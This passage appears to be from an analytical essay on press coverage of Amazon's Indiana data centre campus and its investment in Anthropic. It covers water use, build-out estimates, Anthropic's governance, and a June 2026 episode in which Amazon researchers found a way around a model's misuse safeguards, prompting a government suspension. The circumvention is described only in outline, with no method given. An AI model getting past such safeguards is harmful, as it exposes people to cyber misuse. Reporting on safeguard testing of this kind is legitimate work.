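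Pumping probably contributed, but nobody has published measurements showing how much of the problem Amazon caused. Under Indiana law, a large user found responsible for a failed well can be required to provide drinking water, pay to restore the well or limit its pumping, according to the State of Indiana's *Water Rights Emergency Regulation*. The law covers working small wells from before 1986, and newer ones if they meet construction standards. ABC57's *Where's the Water?* reported on November 18, 2026, that neighbors were still having trouble with their wells.

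Amazon's cooling should need much less water than the construction did. The company says the data centers use no cooling water from October to March and need it for only a few hours on an average day in other months. Weise and Metz wrote that the campus would use millions of gallons a year. For construction, Amazon had asked to pump about 50 million gallons from the ground in one day, which is more than the campus's yearly use unless "millions" meant more than 50 million. Epoch lists the site as air-cooled, which supports Amazon's description of the method but doesn't confirm how much water the site uses.

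### What Amazon has built since

Amazon announced in October 2025 that the campus had opened, with nearly 500,000 Trainium 2 chips in seven buildings, apparently the same seven that Weise and Metz had described in June. Epoch has followed the site since then through satellite images, permits and press reports. In the table, power means electricity for the computers alone, and computing capacity is given as the equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips.

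| Date | Buildings running | Power | Computing capacity | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 7 | 398 megawatts | 300,000 H100s | $15.1 billion |
| December 2025 | 11 | 626 megawatts | 471,000 H100s | $23.7 billion |
| March 2026 | 16 | 910 megawatts | 686,000 H100s | $34.5 billion |
| October 2026 | 18 | 1,037 megawatts | 818,000 H100s | $39.3 billion |
| March 2028 (projected) | 32 | 1,925 megawatts | 1,746,000 H100s | $72.9 billion |

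If these estimates are right, more than half of the planned power is running and the plan in the Times article is on track. The projected 1,925 megawatts would leave about 275 of the 2,200 megawatts that Weise and Metz reported for cooling and other uses, a plausible amount. But Epoch usually can't see whether a building is in use, so it assumes that each one starts running some months after its roof is finished, with adjustments for generators and cooling equipment. Epoch's source for the 500,000 chips is an October 2025 interview with the head of AWS, so that number also comes from Amazon.

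Later articles don't always independently support the Times's reporting. *Amazon's Constellation of Compute*, an AI newsletter's account of Project Rainier, credits the Times for its description of the Indiana plan.

Epoch and the Times disagree about how much Amazon had built by June 2025. Weise and Metz wrote that seven buildings were up, bulldozers were moving dirt for an eighth, and a ninth was due to replace a parking lot. Epoch says buildings 8 through 11 already had roofs in May. The reporters may have counted only one part of the site, which Amazon was building as several campuses, or Epoch may have misdated its images.

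The Times was also slightly off in describing the land as an empty cornfield a year earlier. Epoch dates the first clearing in the northern section to February 2024, 16 months before the article. DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025) gives September 2024 as the start of construction, presumably meaning the buildings. Amazon built the first seven buildings very quickly by either date.

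The projection for 2028 is the weakest of Epoch's numbers. Epoch assumes that the last 14 buildings will take as long as the first 16 did, counting from May 2026, when it says several foundations were visible. But Epoch's entry for June 3, 2026 describes the same land as bare, with no foundations. If the June entry is right, Amazon will probably finish later than March 2028. It could also end up with fewer buildings than planned if the wetland permits are refused.

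## How the reports present Anthropic's concern with safety

Weise's two articles describe Anthropic as a business that needed money and computing power, and the word "safety" doesn't appear in the reprint of either. Yet Anthropic's executives had warned for years that advanced AI could be dangerous, and the company had marketed itself as the careful alternative to OpenAI. The articles therefore leave out much of what made Anthropic an unusual company for Amazon to back.

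### The wording

In WRAL TechWire's version of the March 2024 article, Weise introduced Anthropic as a competitor of OpenAI and Google in building the most advanced AI. She wrote that OpenAI researchers had started the company in 2021 and that many of them had been concerned about OpenAI growing closer to Microsoft. Two paragraphs later, she likened Amazon's deal with Anthropic to Microsoft's with OpenAI. Just before that comparison, she wrote that Anthropic "gets closer to Amazon," almost the same phrase she used for OpenAI and Microsoft.

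Weise left readers to ask for themselves why researchers who were uneasy about OpenAI's ties to Microsoft would accept similar ties to Amazon. She also didn't explain why Microsoft had worried them, so readers could mistake the worry for ordinary corporate politics.

Confino (2023) gave more background in *What is Anthropic?*, a Fortune explainer published the day Amazon announced its first investment. Dario Amodei had been vice president of research at OpenAI, where his sister Daniela, now Anthropic's president, had been vice president of safety and policy. They left in December 2020 and first billed their new company as a "safer" one that would build "reliable" and "steerable" AI.

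In a November 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Amodei denied that the founders left over the Microsoft deal and said they had wanted to pursue their own vision of how to develop AI. By then he had taken billions from Amazon and Google, so he had some reason to play down any objection to big investors. Weise's sentence is consistent with his account, because she wrote only that many of the researchers were concerned. But most readers would probably take this concern as the reason they left.

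Darren Walker of the Ford Foundation told Weise that Anthropic's emergence as a strong competitor was "a good thing for the public and the public interest." The foundation was a new shareholder in Anthropic, so Walker was hardly neutral. He was praising competition, but people who worry about AI risk often argue that competition leaves each company less time to test its models. Walker may have talked about safety too, but Weise quoted only his comments on competition.

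In June 2025, Weise and Metz wrote that Anthropic "aims to create an AI system that matches the human brain," which is the only description of the company's goals in the San Juan reprint. The description doesn't mention Anthropic's concern with safety and would have fitted OpenAI equally well. The Times may have printed more, since the reprint is missing part of the ending.

The Times did mention safety in November 2024, in an article about as long as Weise's from that March. In the Hawaii Tribune-Herald reprint, the Times wrote that Anthropic "has tried to position itself as one of the more responsible actors" in AI, and that its executives had warned that the technology could threaten humanity's survival if developers weren't careful. By writing "tried to position itself," the Times credited Anthropic with an effort but didn't vouch for the result.

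The Times also quoted Matt Garman, the head of AWS, praising Anthropic's "commitment to responsible development." So Amazon was citing safety as part of the appeal, whereas the Amazon statement that Weise had quoted in March was only about customers' experiences. Right after its two sentences on responsibility and risk, the Times explained that Anthropic would spend some of its resources on Amazon's servers, but it didn't discuss whether that spending could affect Anthropic's caution.

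Weise may not have worked on that article, but she knew about the fears. "Ego, Fear and Money," a December 2023 Times article she wrote with Metz, Nico Grant and Mike Isaac, describes how people who were afraid of AI ended up racing to build it. But no confirmed article of hers examines whether Amazon's money affects Anthropic's safety work.

### Whether Anthropic can take the money and stay careful

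Anthropic said in September 2023 that Amazon's investment would not change its governance. Its main safeguard is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has five financially disinterested members and a special class of stock, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. Anthropic has announced that Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, is joining the Trust. The Trust controls appointments to a majority of the board. Amazon's securities carry no votes, as the brokerage INDmoney points out, so on paper Amazon can't vote out a director for delaying a model.

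Under the rules Anthropic set in 2023, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without its members' consent. Amazon has no votes, which probably limits its part in any such change.

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so it must balance shareholders' interests against the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Its directors have a lot of discretion over how to do this, so the requirement does much more to protect a board that wants to put safety first than to compel one that doesn't. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that the requirement could lead some investors to value the stock less.

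Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy days before the 2023 deal. The policy ties the safeguards a model needs to how dangerous its abilities could be. The original version committed Anthropic to pause training if its safeguards fell behind. Amazon can't change the policy, but Anthropic can, and in February 2026 it dropped that firm commitment, arguing that pausing on its own would do little good if its rivals kept going.

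Anthropic has other backers and suppliers. Google held about 14% of the company in June 2026, under a contractual cap of 15%, and Microsoft had committed $5 billion and Nvidia $10 billion, according to Fortune (2026). Gizmodo's *Why Would Amazon’s CEO Try to Kneecap Anthropic by Tattling to Trump?* mentions a reported $200 billion commitment to Google's cloud and a deal to rent a SpaceX data center. The $200 billion is well above the $121.3 billion minimum in Anthropic's prospectus, but either amount shows that Amazon isn't Anthropic's only option.

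Having several suppliers protects Anthropic from Amazon's influence more than from commercial pressure. Anthropic has promised its cloud suppliers enormous sums, which it owes whether or not it has a new model to sell. If it delays a model three months for extra testing, it loses three months of sales from that model and still has to pay its suppliers. That pressure exists even if Amazon has no board seat and no opinion about the model.

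In *Anthropic Is at War With Itself*, an article in The Atlantic, Wong (2026) argued that Anthropic warns loudly about AI's dangers but can't bring itself to slow down. That fairly describes the tension, but it doesn't show that Amazon caused it. Anthropic would need huge amounts of computing power to remain a leading AI developer whoever its investors were, and no public evidence shows that Amazon has asked it to weaken a safeguard.

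### June 2026

The best test so far came in June 2026, and Amazon favored caution. Anthropic released two versions of a new model on June 9. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organizations for defensive work. Three days later the US government intervened, and Anthropic took both versions offline.

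Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the main public record, confirms that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards and that the government knew of their report before it acted. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a "fragile truce." Despite the article's title, the public was without Fable for closer to three weeks.

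Accounts of Andy Jassy's role rely on unnamed sources. One person told Reuters that Jassy was among several tech leaders who had raised concerns with senior officials. The Straits Times and Arab News both ran versions of that Reuters story, titled *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* (2026), so they don't corroborate each other. Constantin's *Amazon's CEO reportedly triggered the government crackdown* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Jassy had told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the researchers' findings.

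Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, gave the fullest account. Two people familiar with Amazon told them that Jassy mentioned the problem on June 11, during a previously scheduled call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Bessent, which he did that day, stressing that he was worried about the cyber abilities of all the leading models, not just Anthropic's. Herrera and Nolan also reported that Amazon had promptly notified Anthropic. This account is favorable to Amazon, as one might expect from people close to the company.

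Other accounts suggest that Jassy may have set off the order without being the main reason for it. An unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, but Nolan (2026) wrote in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that it was unclear whether the tests followed such a request. The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* assigns responsibility to other companies as well. The Washington Post, as cited by Herrera and Nolan, reported that the National Security Agency had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable's release.

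David Sacks, a White House adviser, gave the government's side on the record. He said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found the weakness, and that Amodei refused officials' request to fix it or withdraw the model. A person familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company got 90 minutes and no earlier warning of a national security threat. Both accounts could be true, since Amodei could have refused within the 90 minutes.

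Amazon did not confirm that Jassy had spoken to anyone. A spokesperson said it was "not uncommon for governments to seek our counsel on potential security risks" and that Amazon doesn't share the details. This suggests that the government came to Amazon first, but the spokesperson didn't say so.

Anthropic obeyed the order but objected to it. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company called the weakness narrow and said other public models could do the same things. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a fair and transparent process set out in law. After more testing, it maintained that the Amazon researchers had not exposed any ability unique to its new models. It strengthened the safeguards anyway, although this meant blocking more harmless requests. It also began working with Amazon, Microsoft,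 Google and others on a common way to judge how serious such weaknesses are.

Weise has no confirmed byline on any of this, although a dispute involving Amazon's chief executive is squarely on her beat.

Amazon's researchers tested the model and reported a problem, while Anthropic argued for keeping it available. I would have expected an investor to press for a faster release, if anything. If Sacks is right that Amodei refused to withdraw the model, that somewhat supports critics who think commercial pressure makes Anthropic less cautious. But Anthropic also had a serious technical argument, and the government eventually let Fable return with the same basic design and an added safeguard.

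The episode also showed a limit of Anthropic's governance. The Trust and the nonvoting shares restrict what Amazon can do inside Anthropic, but not what Jassy tells the Treasury secretary. Amazon was one of the first companies to get an earlier Mythos model for security work, and it also sells Anthropic's models and has influence with the government. Having other cloud suppliers didn't help Anthropic either, because the order applied to the models wherever they ran.

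Gizmodo speculated that Amazon was sending Anthropic a warning over its deals with Google, or protecting its own security products. I doubt it. Amazon's holdings in Anthropic were worth tens of billions of dollars and Anthropic was preparing to go public, so getting Anthropic's best model banned would have been very expensive for Amazon. A simpler explanation is that Amazon's security team found a real weakness and its chief executive mentioned it to officials.

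### Whether Weise should have said more

There is a decent case for leaving safety out. The March 2024 article was a short same-day story about a payment, and the June 2025 one was about land, chips and electricity. Anthropic's claims to be careful are also good marketing, and a reporter who repeats them without checking promotes the company. The Times had covered Anthropic's concern with safety elsewhere. Confino recalled that Amodei had once told the paper he would rather Claude be boring than dangerous.

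But safety was also part of the business story. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst named Rolfes called it central to Anthropic's brand and said that failures by AI models could bring lawsuits, tighter regulation, slower releases and lost trust among business customers. Weise couldn't have foreseen that June 2026 interview, which came two years after her first article. The Trust and the scaling policy were both public by March 2024, though, and the Times published two sentences on responsibility and risk that November.

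I think the omission hurt the March 2024 article more. Weise had already mentioned the founders' concern about Microsoft and compared Amazon's deal to Microsoft's, so she could have explained why the comparison mattered with one more sentence about safety. The June 2025 article was about the campus, and leaving out Anthropic's governance was reasonable. But Weise and Metz had just told readers that Anthropic was trying to build such powerful AI, and it would have helped to add that the company considers it dangerous.
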